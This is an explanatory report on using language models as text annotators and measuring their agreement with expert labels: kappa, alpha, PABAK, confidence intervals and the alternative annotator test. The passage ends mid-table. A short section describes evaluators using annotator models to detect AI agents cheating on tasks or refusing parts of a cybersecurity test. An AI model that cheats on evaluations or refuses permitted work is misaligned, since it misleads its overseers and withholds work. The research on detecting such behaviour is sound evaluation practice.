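# Using a Language Model as an Annotator: Agreement with Experts and the Risk of Tuning Prompts on Few Labels

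## What does it mean to use a language model as an annotator?

Text annotation means reading texts one by one and giving each a label from a fixed set, according to written criteria. Political scientists annotate news reports to record which ones describe a protest, education researchers score students' answers, and engineers label messages to train a classifier. The labels turn prose into data that a researcher can count, compare over time or use in a statistical model.

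Even when experts agree on the criteria for labelling texts, they may have time to label only a small fraction of them. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) drew on a collection of 2.6 million tweets about content moderation, of which research assistants labelled 2,382. Many teams label only a few hundred texts. A large language model (LLM), a program trained to predict text and able to follow written instructions, can label the rest. The researcher gives it the criteria and one text, and it returns a label. A model used this way is an annotator model. The researcher then uses the labels people made by hand to check how far to trust the model's labels.

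### One text, from codebook to label

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) describes a case from education research. University students told a chatbot their study goals for the coming week. The chatbot was rule-based and asked everyone the same questions. The researcher Gabrielle Martins van Jaarsveld wrote a rubric to score how specific each student's goal was.

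| Score | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Extremely broad; vague terms with no description | "Prepare for the tutorial." |
| 1 | Some description, but some vague terms remain | Preparing for Friday's tutorial by reading all the materials |
| 2 | No vague term left undescribed, or a boundary that pins the vague terms down | Preparing for Friday's tutorial by reading the five articles assigned on the course site |

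A codebook is the written criteria that an annotator applies, with definitions, rules and examples. Expert labels are the scores that trained people give using the codebook. Many authors call them gold labels or ground truth.

One student began with "I would like to catch up on my geography reading". Asked for details, the student proposed reading the book for last week and this week, or else taking notes from friends' notes, and measuring progress by pages written per day. The plan was to see how much there was to do, get help from friends, and take notes day by day. A human annotator with the rubric would probably choose 1, ruling out 0 because the student names the materials and 2 because the student leaves the amount of reading unspecified.

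For a model, the same job starts with a system prompt, which describes the task and stays the same for every text, and a user prompt, which contains the one dialogue to be scored. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one, and repeats. It therefore scores the dialogue by completing a text in which only "0", "1" and "2" count as answers. Fang and colleagues sent the geography dialogue to a model and got back a long commentary that ended in a score of 1. This format is awkward for thousands of texts because software has to extract the score from phrases such as "this conversation scores a 2". They therefore required structured output, a fixed form with an integer field for the score and a text field for the reasoning. The model returned 1 again, and that number goes into the dataset beside the dialogue.

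The prompt in this first run did not contain the rubric. It only told the model to score specificity from 0 to 2. On ten dialogues the model matched the expert score three times and scored exactly one point too high the other seven. In one of those seven, its written justification described the goal as "specific, measurable, and actionable", although measurability is a separate characteristic in Martins van Jaarsveld's scheme. Fang and colleagues rewrote the prompt until it held the full rubric, rules for unclear cases and scored examples. The final version asks for separate scores on four characteristics, including measurability. Agreement with the expert, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.222 to 0.894. The higher figure comes from the revision stage, and such figures tend to overstate how well a prompt works.

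### What goes into the prompt, and which labels stay out of it

*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, a 2026 paper on codebook revision, calls the codebook "the primary lever for controlling annotation quality" because it contains the expertise that human annotators used to bring. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, suggest a layout that people and machines can both use. Each label has a one-sentence definition, a clarification of what belongs, a negative clarification of what does not, and a positive and a negative example. Their codebook for political violence in Pakistan shows why the negative clarifications matter. It labels a clash between two crowds a riot, but a clash between a crowd and the police is generally a violent political demonstration, a distinction that nobody could infer from the everyday meaning of "riot".

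A zero-shot prompt gives instructions but no labelled texts. Researchers can add in-context examples, which are labelled texts that show how the criteria apply (few-shot prompting). In the goal-setting study, each example gives a whole dialogue, its score and the reason for the score. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out its reasoning before it gives the label. A reasoning model, which is trained to work at length before it answers, does this whether or not the prompt asks. The model writes one token after another, so an explanation written after the score cannot have influenced it. The form that Fang and colleagues used puts the score field before the reasoning field, so the text in the reasoning field justifies the score after the fact, even where the instructions recommend step-by-step analysis.

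Expert labels serve a different purpose from in-context examples, and a careful project divides them into three sets before anyone starts writing the prompt. Researchers can inspect the development set freely while they work on it. They use the selection set once, to choose among a fixed list of finished prompts. They use the test set only after every choice is final, to produce the published estimate. Fang and colleagues recommend 10–20% of the labels for development, 40–60% for selection and 20–30% for testing. With 300 labelled dialogues, that could mean 45, 180 and 75. Many projects merge the first two sets. Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, refined each prompt on 250 labelled texts, then measured performance on 1,000 others.

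Pangakis and Wolken call this revision "prompt tuning", a term machine-learning researchers also use for a training method. In Pangakis and Wolken's sense, a person or an automatic search rewords a prompt to bring the labels closer to the expert ones, and anyone can read and criticise the result. The training method works on vectors, the lists of numbers into which a model converts tokens. It places extra vectors that correspond to no words in front of the input and adjusts them by gradient descent on labelled examples, while the model itself stays fixed. This requires access to the model's internals, and nobody can read the resulting vectors as instructions. Annotation projects nearly always use the term for rewording, and so does this report.

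### The model as a measuring instrument

Fang and colleagues treat an annotator model as a measuring instrument, as do Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) in *Validating LLMs in social science*. Users can measure an instrument's error by testing it on cases with known values. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy is still useful to someone who has checked it. The seven scores that came out one point too high are also systematic errors, because they all lean in one direction. Random error goes in both directions and harms an analysis in a different way.

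When a language model is used as an annotator, the measuring instrument includes the model's exact version, the prompt, settings such as temperature (which controls how random the output is), and the rule that extracts a label from the answer. Törnberg (2024), in *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, warns that the same prompt can give different results on another model, even one of similar size. An agreement score therefore applies only to the combination that was tested. If a team switches to a newer model, the new instrument is probably better, but nobody has yet estimated its error.

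A model's labels are also harder to check than a bathroom scale's readings, because for many texts no one knows the true label. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) point out in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that a model's label may differ from a person's because the model is wrong, the person is wrong, or the text and the rule allow more than one defensible label. In the goal-setting study's pilot, agreement among four annotators with PhD-level expertise was above 0.85, which suggests that the rubric settles most cases. People agree much less on vaguer concepts, and it makes little sense to expect closer agreement from the model.

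Training a classifier, the older way to automate annotation, uses expert labels to adjust the program's internal parameters, so the program learns the concept from examples. An annotator model's parameters stay fixed. It gets the concept from the codebook and from what it absorbed about language and the world in its original training, and researchers use the expert labels mainly to check its output. This is why a few hundred labels can be enough to start. The drawback is that an annotator model may apply a familiar word in its familiar sense rather than the researcher's, whereas a trained classifier has been fitted to the researcher's own labels. Pangakis and Wolken found that classifiers with enough training data beat GPT-4, the strongest model at the time of their analysis, and that GPT-4 did better only when training texts were few. Models have improved a great deal since, so the result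 is better evidence that this trade-off exists than of how many training texts a classifier now needs to win. The two approaches can also be combined. Halterman and Keith improved small models considerably by fine-tuning them, which means updating their parameters on human-coded examples.

Asking a model for its own opinion looks almost the same as asking it to annotate. Desai and colleagues cite a published prompt that asks whether a post is offensive, 1 for yes and 0 for no, without defining "offensive". The answer reflects the model's unstated default notion of offensiveness. Halterman and Keith note that definitions of a protest differ. One well-known dataset includes rallies in support of a person or issue, while another coding scheme excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy. A model that relies on its own idea of a protest applies neither definition. Definitions of goal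 specificity differ too. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the specificity of people's goals from 0 to 4 by adding up time frame and measurability, whereas the goal-setting rubric keeps measurability separate from specificity. Neither codebook is wrong, but a score means little to a reader who does not know which one produced it.

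A model given a codebook may still use the ordinary meaning of a label instead of the codebook's definition. Halterman and Keith saw signs of this in models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, which are weak by current standards. Researchers should test whether a given model follows a given codebook each time.

### How the practice spread

Before LLMs, researchers who wanted labels at scale used word lists, trained classifiers or crowd workers, who were hired online and whose labels were cheaper than experts' but usually noisier. *Is GPT-3 a Good Data Annotator?* (2022) tested the generation of models before ChatGPT. A paper by Gilardi and colleagues, posted in March 2023, brought the idea to a wide audience. They gave ChatGPT the exact instructions they had written for their research assistants and had it label 6,183 tweets and news articles for relevance, topic, stance and framing. Using the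 assistants' labels as the standard, they found that ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers on average. It cost under $0.003 a label, roughly a thirtieth of the crowd workers' price. The accuracy comparison included only texts on which both assistants had agreed, which probably left out many of the hard ones.

Within weeks, *Testing the Reliability of ChatGPT for Text Annotation and Classification* (2023) warned against assuming that ChatGPT had made manual annotation unnecessary and urged comparison with human labels. In October 2024, Törnberg wrote that use had "exploded" and that the field was "something of an academic Wild West", with no shared standards for authors or reviewers. Annotation had also become cheap. Pangakis and Wolken labelled about 75,000 texts with GPT-4 for under $500.

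The most selective journals adopted the method more slowly. Desai and colleagues searched 2,143 papers published in eight flagship social science journals between 2022 and late 2025 and found 27 that used an LLM to measure a social concept, in 50 tasks. In 13 of the papers, the researchers left the concept as a single word or short phrase for at least one task, and they reported no validation for 8 of the 50 tasks. The sample is small and comes from the first wave of papers, but later authors are likely to copy these practices.

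Researchers use language models to annotate many kinds of text. *Is Bitcoin A Hedge Against Central Banking?* (2026) uses models to sort messages by their stance on monetary policy and checks the results against 1,095 hand-labelled messages. *Are you an AI?* (2026), a study of crisis-counselling chats in which clients suspected that the counsellor was a machine, gave GPT-4o the full codebook and two labelled examples per class. Privacy can be a motive as well as scale. According to the HBS AI Institute at Harvard, OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* used LLM-based classifiers to sort about 1.1 million conversations without researchers reading any user messages.

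AI developers and government testers now use language models to annotate transcripts from AI agents. An agent that works through a long task leaves a transcript of its messages, commands and errors, and evaluators want to know whether it refused, cheated or ran into a broken tool. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used LLM reviewers to look for cheating because it had too many transcripts for people to read. The UK AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes an open-source tool that the institute helped build for this work. People in this field use the terms "scanner", "autograder" and "LLM-as-a-judge", but a model that applies a written rubric to a transcript is annotating it.

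In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe using a language model to check whether agents were refusing parts of a cybersecurity test, as they suspected. A keyword search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed many refusals because models refuse in varied language, so the researchers wrote a rubric with four categories, from no refusal to a persistent refusal that never attempts the task. In early runs, the annotator model sometimes carried on with the cybersecurity task in the transcript instead of grading it, so they made the context explicit in the prompt. They also recommend checking the model's labels against human labels. One careful person is enough to label plain facts, such as whether a command succeeded. They advise using several people to judge harmfulness or tone, since people often disagree about these.

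## How is agreement between a model and experts measured?

A researcher measures agreement on a set of texts that the expert and the model have both labelled without access to each other's labels. Suppose a political scientist wants to know which of 1,000 news reports describe a protest. The expert finds a protest in 100, so the prevalence (the share of texts that belong to the class of interest) is 10%. Comparing the model's labels with the expert's gives four counts: the reports that both label as protests, those that only the expert does, those that only the model does, and those that neither does.

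| | Model: protest | Model: no protest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: protest | 85 (true positives) | 15 (missed) | 100 |
| Expert: no protest | 45 (false alarms) | 855 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

Researchers call this a confusion matrix. Most measures of agreement are simple arithmetic on its cells.

### Percent agreement, precision, recall and F1

Percent agreement is the share of texts to which the model and the expert give the same label, which here is (85 + 855) / 1,000 = 94%. When the expert's labels are treated as the truth, this is called accuracy. A program that answered "no protest" every time would still reach 90%, so researchers use measures that leave out the true negatives to find out how well the model handles protests.

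| Measure | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of the texts flagged by the model that are protests | true positives / (true positives + false alarms) | 85 / 130 = 65% |
| Recall: share of the protests that the model found | true positives / (true positives + missed) | 85 / 100 = 85% |
| F1: harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false alarms + missed) | 170 / 230 = 0.74 |

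About a third of the reports that the model labeled as protests are therefore something else, which the 94% does not show. Specificity is the equivalent of recall for the other class. It is the share of non-protests that the model labeled correctly, here 855 / 900 = 95%.

Precision and recall treat the expert's labels as correct. If the expert and the model switch roles, precision and recall swap values but F1 stays the same, so F1 can also measure agreement between two people when neither is the reference. Medical researchers call F1 positive agreement and pair it with negative agreement, which is computed in the same way from the true negatives. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes examiners who reached 94% positive agreement on a yes-or-no finding but only 22% negative agreement, meaning they rarely agreed on who lacked it.

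### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two annotators would reach by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, here 0.94. Pₑ is the expected agreement if both annotators handed out labels at random while keeping their own rates. The expert uses "protest" 10% of the time and the model 13%, so they would both choose it for 0.10 × 0.13 = 1.3% of texts. They would both choose "no protest" for 0.90 × 0.87 = 78.3%. That makes Pₑ = 0.796, and

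κ = (0.94 − 0.796) / (1 − 0.796) = 0.144 / 0.204 ≈ 0.71

The pair achieved 71% of the possible improvement over chance. With more than two labels, Pₑ is the sum of these products over all the labels. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance level, and negative values mean that the annotators agreed less often than expected by chance. The program that always answers "no protest" has a kappa of 0 because its 90% agreement equals its chance agreement.

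The chance agreement in kappa, Pₑ, is a baseline for comparison. Critics of kappa object to this baseline because annotators don't label news reports at random. *Measuring agreement among several raters* reports the statistician Kilem Gwet's objection that kappa estimates chance agreement from all the labels, including those that annotators gave with good reason. When one label dominates, Pₑ is high and kappa may be low even though the annotators rarely disagree.

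### The same annotator at different prevalences

If the same model labels a balanced sample of 500 protest reports and 500 other reports, and still labels 85% of the protest reports and 95% of the others correctly, it produces 425 true positives, 75 false negatives, 25 false positives and 475 true negatives. Agreement falls to 90% and kappa rises to 0.80. The table adds a corpus in which only 1% of reports describe a protest.

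| Prevalence | Percent agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 50% | 0.80 | 94% | 0.89 |
| 10% | 94% | 80% | 0.71 | 65% | 0.74 |
| 1% | 95% | 93% | 0.24 | 15% | 0.25 |

Percent agreement is the average of recall and specificity, weighted by how common each class is. As protests become rarer, it rises because this model does better on non-protests, while kappa falls because chance agreement rises faster than observed agreement. Zhao (2026), in *Annotation Agreement in the LLM Era*, holds agreement fixed at 82% and gets a kappa of 0.64 at 50% prevalence, 0.39 at 10% and 0.066 at 1%. Those values fit an annotator who is right on 82% of texts in each class.

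Whether this is a defect of kappa depends on what the researcher wants to know. At 1% prevalence, about six in seven flagged texts are false alarms, so the low kappa reflects a real drop in how useful the flagged texts are. But the annotator's skill is the same in all three rows, so researchers should not rank two models by kappas from datasets with different prevalence.

The problem also affects how researchers choose which texts to label. Fang and colleagues advise balancing the expert-labelled set across labels so that a few categories do not dominate the evaluation. That is good advice for estimating recall on a rare class, since a random sample may contain very few cases of it. But precision, kappa and percent agreement from a balanced sample do not describe an unbalanced corpus. Recall and specificity do carry over, if the sampled texts are typical of their class, and precision at the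 real prevalence π follows from them:

precision = recall × π / (recall × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

With recall of 85%, specificity of 95% and π = 0.10, precision is 65%. A team that reported the 94% from its balanced sample would overstate precision on its full dataset by 29 percentage points.

### A case with 93% agreement and a kappa near zero

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied how AI agents reason during scientific tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 annotated each agent's transcript, or trace, by marking steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence and so on, then linking them. Three domain experts reviewed these annotations in 25 of the 626 traces. Any two experts agreed on 92.6% of the annotations overall, yet their average Cohen's kappa was 0.067, and four of the six pairwise values were slightly below zero.

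The experts had accepted nearly everything as correct, so chance agreement was almost as high as observed agreement. Ríos-García and colleagues argued that this deflated kappa and added the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, which fixes chance agreement at one half whatever labels the annotators used. With two possible labels the formula becomes

PABAK = (Pₒ − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 2Pₒ − 1

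and the average came to 0.853, which they called substantial agreement. The idea is an old one. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the formula for Bennett's S, a coefficient from 1954 that assumes all categories are equally likely, and with two categories it is identical to PABAK.

PABAK depends only on percent agreement, so 92.6% agreement gives about 0.85 whether the experts agreed on which annotations were wrong or never did. In the published figures, expert R1 agreed with the model on 92.8% of the steps it had marked and expert R2 on 99.3%, which means R1 rejected roughly 39 steps and R2 roughly 4. The two experts disagreed with each other on 43 of 542 steps. Since 39 + 4 = 43, they apparently never rejected the same step, yet their PABAK was 0.841.

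This may mean either that the annotations were so good that the few rejections were slips or matters of taste, or that the experts disagreed about what counts as a wrong annotation. With so few rejections, kappa cannot show which explanation is right, and PABAK does not help. A better test would use a sample with more errors, for instance by adding some deliberately wrong annotations.

The paper reports the experts' agreement with the model only as a percentage, 95.7%, and treats it as a good sign that this exceeds the 92.6% agreement between humans. But when two experts never reject the same annotation, their disagreement with each other equals the sum of their disagreements with the model, so each must agree more with the model than with the other expert. The experts also seem to have judged only annotations that the model had made. If so, links the model missed would not lower its agreement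 score, even though some of the paper's findings, such as evidence that agents collected but never used, depend on links being absent.

*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) reports the same pattern but draws the opposite conclusion. Three language models judged the same set of answers, and kappa between them averaged 0.118. In one category agreement was high because all three models answered "False" nearly every time. The paper interprets the low kappa as real disagreement about which answers deserved the label. To decide which interpretation fits a given case, a researcher needs to know how many texts received the rare label and how often both annotators gave it to the same text.

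Many researchers now report several agreement measures together. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports chance-corrected measures alongside raw agreement to separate real inconsistency from the effects of extreme label imbalance. *Virtual audits of the urban streetscape*, a study of street ratings made from online images, recommends reporting PABAK alongside kappa because PABAK ignores differences in prevalence and assumes that neither annotator favors one label.

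### Ordered labels, continuous scores and more than two annotators

Ordinary kappa counts every mismatch the same, which suits nominal labels, such as news topics, that have no order. On an ordered scale, a 2 where the expert gave 1 is a smaller error than a 2 where the expert gave 0. Weighted kappa takes this into account:

κw = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ eᵢⱼ)

Here oᵢⱼ is the share of texts that the expert scored i and the model scored j, eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, and wᵢⱼ is the penalty for that mismatch. Linear weights use the distance |i − j| and quadratic weights use its square. If every mismatch has a penalty of 1, the formula gives ordinary kappa.

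Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form, α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ. Dₒ is the average penalty between labels that different annotators gave to the same text, and Dₑ is the average penalty between labels drawn at random from the pool of everyone's labels. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. The researcher picks a penalty that suits the scale: 0 or 1 for nominal labels, the squared difference for interval scores, and a distance based on ranks for ordered labels. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through an example with four observers, twelve items and seven missing labels. Alpha is 0.743 when the labels are treated as nominal, but rises to 0.815 when they are treated as ordered and 0.849 as interval, because most of the disagreements were between neighbouring values. Readers therefore need to know which penalty a paper used to interpret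 its alpha.

When two annotators give nominal labels and none are missing, alpha is close to Cohen's kappa but not equal to it, as James states. In Krippendorff's ten-item example, where two observers match on six items, alpha is 0.095 and kappa is 0.091. They differ because kappa uses each annotator's own label rates, while alpha pools them. With 1,000 texts the two values are usually almost the same (both are 0.71 for the protest table), but the difference matters when the model assigns one label more often than the experts do.

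In the first run by Fang and colleagues, the model scored seven of ten student goals one point too high. Agreement was 0.222 by alpha with the interval penalty, but other measures give very different results for the same ten pairs of scores.

| Measure | Value on the ten pairs |
|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 30% |
| Cohen's kappa, unweighted | −0.03 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.15 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, interval | 0.22 |
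| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.36 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.69 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.7 points |

Quadratic kappa is higher than alpha because its chance baseline includes the model's tendency to score high, so part of the systematic error counts as expected disagreement. Pearson correlation is higher still because it measures only whether the two sets of scores rise and fall together. A model that scored every item one point above the expert would have a perfect correlation.

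For continuous scores, such as a rating from 0 to 100, researchers mostly use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between texts, rather than from noise or differences between annotators. Some versions ignore a constant offset between annotators, so researchers should report which version they used. Mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's and the expert's scores, is also useful because it is in the units of the scale.

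| Type of label | Suitable measures | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal (fact, issue, rule) | Cohen's kappa for two annotators; nominal alpha for more, or with labels missing; precision, recall and F1 for each class | Percent agreement looks high when one label dominates |
| Ordered (0, 1, 2) | Weighted kappa; ordinal alpha | The result depends on the penalty scheme |
| Continuous (0 to 100) | ICC for absolute agreement; interval alpha; mean absolute error | Correlation ignores a constant offset |

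Passages that annotators mark inside a longer text need other measures, because the annotators may also disagree about where a passage begins and ends.

With several annotators, a single coefficient can make it hard to see which one disagrees with the others. *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) had two people and a model pipeline label 96 papers. It mainly used Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among three or more annotators, and also computed Cohen's kappa for pairs. The pairwise values show whether the model disagrees with the people more than they disagree with each other.

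### How wide the uncertainty is

All these figures are estimates from a sample of texts. If a model labels 45 of 50 texts correctly, its accuracy on that sample is 90%, but its accuracy on the whole corpus could be noticeably higher or lower. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for a proportion p measured on n texts:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 45 out of 50 the range is roughly 79% to 96%. At one end the model gets one text in five wrong and at the other one in twenty-five. With 180 correct out of 200 the range is 85% to 93%, and with 450 out of 500 it is 87% to 92%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z √(p(1 − p)/n), works poorly near 100%: for 50 correct out of 50 it gives a range of zero width, while Wilson's gives 93% to 100%.

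Recall is even less certain, because it is calculated only from the texts that belong to the class. Fifty random reports from the protest corpus would contain about five protests. If the model found four of them, the Wilson interval for recall would run from 38% to 96%. Even the full set of 1,000 reports contains only 100 protests, and the interval for the model's recall of 85% runs from 77% to 91%.

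A 95% confidence interval for kappa needs a different calculation. The standard large-sample formula gives about 0.64 to 0.78 for the protest table, and 0.48 to 0.93 for a table with the same proportions but only 100 texts. Researchers can also use the bootstrap, in which they draw texts from the sample at random with replacement, recompute kappa, repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results. The bootstrap also works for alpha and F1.

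These confidence intervals assume that the texts are independent. The 92.6% agreement in the AI-scientist study was computed from 2,492 comparisons, but they come from only 25 traces and three experts, and annotations from the same trace are probably similar. Resampling whole traces would account for this and give a wider interval than treating every comparison as independent. Neither approach accounts for mistakes in the expert labels.

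### Per-class figures and the disagreements themselves

Models with the same kappa can make different kinds of errors. If the expert had found 130 protests and the model had flagged 100, with 85 in common, agreement, kappa and F1 would be the same as before, but precision would be 85% and recall 65%. A researcher who wants a set of protests with few false positives to read closely would prefer this model, while one who must not miss any protests would prefer the original. Publishing the four counts lets readers calculate whichever figure they need.

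The more labels there are, the more easily an average can hide poor performance on one of them. Wang, Pobbathi and Chen (2026), in *LAMUS*, sorted sentences from US court opinions into six roles and reported a kappa of 0.85 for human verification. In their annotation guide, they warn that "Issue" is a narrow category and that many issue sentences could be mistaken for facts. If most of the errors were in that category, the overall kappa would barely change, but researchers studying the questions courts decide would have poor data. *Listening to the Workforce* (2026), which uses a model to code construction workers' posts about safety, faces the same difficulty because most codes are "absent" for most posts. The study rejected raw accuracy as its main measure, computed precision, recall and F1 for every code, and inspected the confusion matrices. It then averaged the results with more weight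 on common codes. A macro average, which weights every code equally, would reveal a failing rare code more clearly, though the figures for each code show it best.

Someone also has to read the texts on which the model and the expert differ. According to Fang and colleagues, this can show that the expert made a mistake, that the model broke the output rules (for example, by returning a score outside the scale), or that the model missed a nuance or an exception. If the expert made a mistake, the label should be corrected and the change recorded, and rewording the prompt would not help.

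On subjective tasks, disagreements may mean that the expert labels themselves are doubtful. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) computed weighted kappa between every pair of experts, then between the median expert rating and the model. It also computed F1 with the median as the ground truth, to show how uninformative F1 is when experts disagree. A score of 0.6 against the median might be poor if the experts nearly always agree, but about as good as possible if they often disagree.

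Labels can also be wrong when agreement is high. James points out that annotators may agree because their guidelines are oversimplified or biased. Zhao warns that two language models may agree because they learned from similar data and make the same mistakes. A high kappa between models is therefore no substitute for comparison with experts.

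## When is a model good enough to stand in for an expert?

A researcher who measures a kappa of 0.71 between a model and an expert still has to decide whether the model can take over the labelling. That depends on whose labels serve as the reference and how well another expert would score against them.

### One expert, a majority vote or a discussed consensus

The cheapest reference is one expert's labels, but these include the expert's slips and personal readings of the codebook, and a model is marked wrong when it doesn't repeat them. If three or more experts label each text, taking the majority label removes most slips, as long as the experts make them independently. The majority label will still be wrong where most of the experts share a misreading, and it doesn't show whether they were unanimous or split two to one.

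Experts reach a discussed consensus by labeling alone, then going through the texts on which they differ and settling each label together. Discussion gives an expert who noticed a sentence or a rule that the others missed a chance to persuade them, whereas a vote would overrule that expert. It takes more expert time than a vote, and a senior or stubborn participant can sway the group. The labels from before the discussion are worth keeping, because the consensus alone isn't enough to calculate human-human agreement.

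The choice of reference changes a model's score even if its labels stay the same. Suppose half the texts belong to a class, each expert labels 85% of them correctly, and the experts' mistakes are independent.

| Reference | Kappa of a model that is always right | Kappa of a model as accurate as one expert |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Majority of three experts | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Majority of five experts | 0.95 | 0.66 |

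A model that makes no mistakes scores only 0.70 against a single expert, because the expert mislabels 15% of the texts. Real experts tend to mislabel the same hard texts, so adding experts helps less than the table suggests.

### Why experts should label without seeing the model's answer

Experts can build a set of reference labels much faster by correcting a model's labels than by labelling from scratch. *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) measured how this affects the experts' labels. Four policy experts assigned topics from a list of 20 to the paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one transcript unaided and another in which GPT-4's topics were already marked, with instructions to check and correct them. Every transcript went to two experts, one with suggestions and one without.

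Cohen's kappa between expert and model averaged 0.44 when the experts worked unaided and 0.72 when they saw suggestions. On one transcript, it was 0.37 unaided and 0.84 with suggestions. The experts' speed rose from 96 to 225 words a minute when they saw suggestions.

Choi and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Some of it may instead reflect better labels, since an expert with 20 topics to keep in mind can overlook one that the model correctly identifies. The study had too few experts and transcripts (four of each) to separate these explanations, and no independently verified labels to compare with. The cause hardly matters for validation, though, because a team that used the corrected labels as its reference would have reported a kappa of 0.72 for a model that scored 0.44 against experts working unaided.

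The suggestions also affected the topic list the experts agreed on. Before the labelling, the same four people had split into two pairs, and each pair drafted a list. The pair that saw GPT-4's 22 topics mostly kept, merged or removed them and finished with 12, while the unaided pair finished with 27. All four then negotiated a final list of 20. They kept "Policing & Surveillance", which GPT-4 had missed and which came up in only a few paragraphs, because the experts who wanted it argued hard for it. But many topics on the final list came from GPT-4's suggestions.

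The experts in the AI-scientist study also saw the model's annotations before giving their own verdicts. Later corrections by experts can also bias the reference labels toward the model. If an expert rereads only the texts where the model disagreed with the reference, every label that changes in a yes-no task will match the model's, and any errors the two share will remain. It is safer to also reread a random sample of the agreements and to hide the source of each label.

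### Why a fixed cut-off does not settle the matter

Many researchers compare their agreement coefficient with a conventional cut-off. Krippendorff advised relying on labels when alpha is at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8, and many authors apply the same values to kappa. These standards are reasonable for a group of human coders, but they work badly as a test of a model when the experts fall short of them. In the table above, a model exactly as accurate as the experts scores below 0.67 against all three references, and a perfect model scores below 0.8 against a single expert.

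On real datasets, a cut-off of 0.8 for alpha can accept a model that lowers agreement too much and reject one that raises it. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) replaced one of every three human labels with a model's label and recalculated alpha. On expert ratings of image captions, the humans alone reached 0.87. With a Gemini or GPT model in the panel, alpha was 0.82 to 0.85, above the strictest cut-off of 0.8, but every model failed the paper's test because agreement fell too much. On star ratings of restaurant reviews, the humans alone reached only 0.72. Including a model raised alpha to between 0.77 and 0.79, still below 0.8, and every model passed.

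### The alternative annotator test, step by step

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the model with another human annotator instead of using a cut-off. Their procedure, the alt-test, needs at least three human annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 randomly chosen texts that they have all labelled.

Comparing the model and each expert with the majority vote would be simpler, but it favors the experts because each expert's own vote counts toward the majority. In the 85% example, an expert agrees with a majority of three that includes their own vote on 87% of texts, while an equally accurate model agrees with it on 81%. The alt-test removes this advantage by leaving out one expert at a time.

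1. Leave out expert A. For each text, A's score is the share of the remaining experts who gave the same label as A. The model's score is the share who gave the same label as the model. (For numerical ratings, the score depends on the distance from the others' ratings.)
2. Find the share of texts on which the model scored at least as high as A. This is the model's advantage probability, ρᶠ. A's advantage probability, ρʰ, is the share on which A scored at least as high as the model. Ties count towards both.
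3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from ρʰ, because a model's labels are cheaper than an expert's. Then use a paired t-test to check whether ρᶠ is significantly higher than ρʰ − ε.
4. Repeat this for every expert and correct the p-values for multiple tests.
5. Calculate the winning rate, the share of experts against whom the model's result is still significant. The model passes if the rate is at least 0.5.

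Suppose experts A and B give a student's goal a score of 1, expert C gives it a 2, and the model gives it a 1. With A left out, A and the model each match one of the two remaining experts, so they tie. With C left out, the model matches both remaining experts and C matches neither, so the model is closer.

Now take 100 texts on which expert A is strictly closer to the others 12 times, the model is strictly closer 8 times, and they tie 80 times. Then ρᶠ = 0.88 and ρʰ = 0.92. For the t-test, each text counts as +1 if A was closer, −1 if the model was closer, and 0 for a tie. The average, d̄, is A's lead of 0.04, and the standard deviation, s, is 0.448. The test statistic is

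t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

With ε = 0.1, t = (0.04 − 0.1) / 0.0448 = −1.34 and the one-sided p-value is 0.09, so the model does not win against A. With ε = 0.2, t = −3.57 and p is about 0.0003, so the model wins.

A full test includes the other experts. Suppose the counts for B and C are as follows.

| Expert left out | Expert closer | Model closer | Ties | p at ε = 0.1 | p at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
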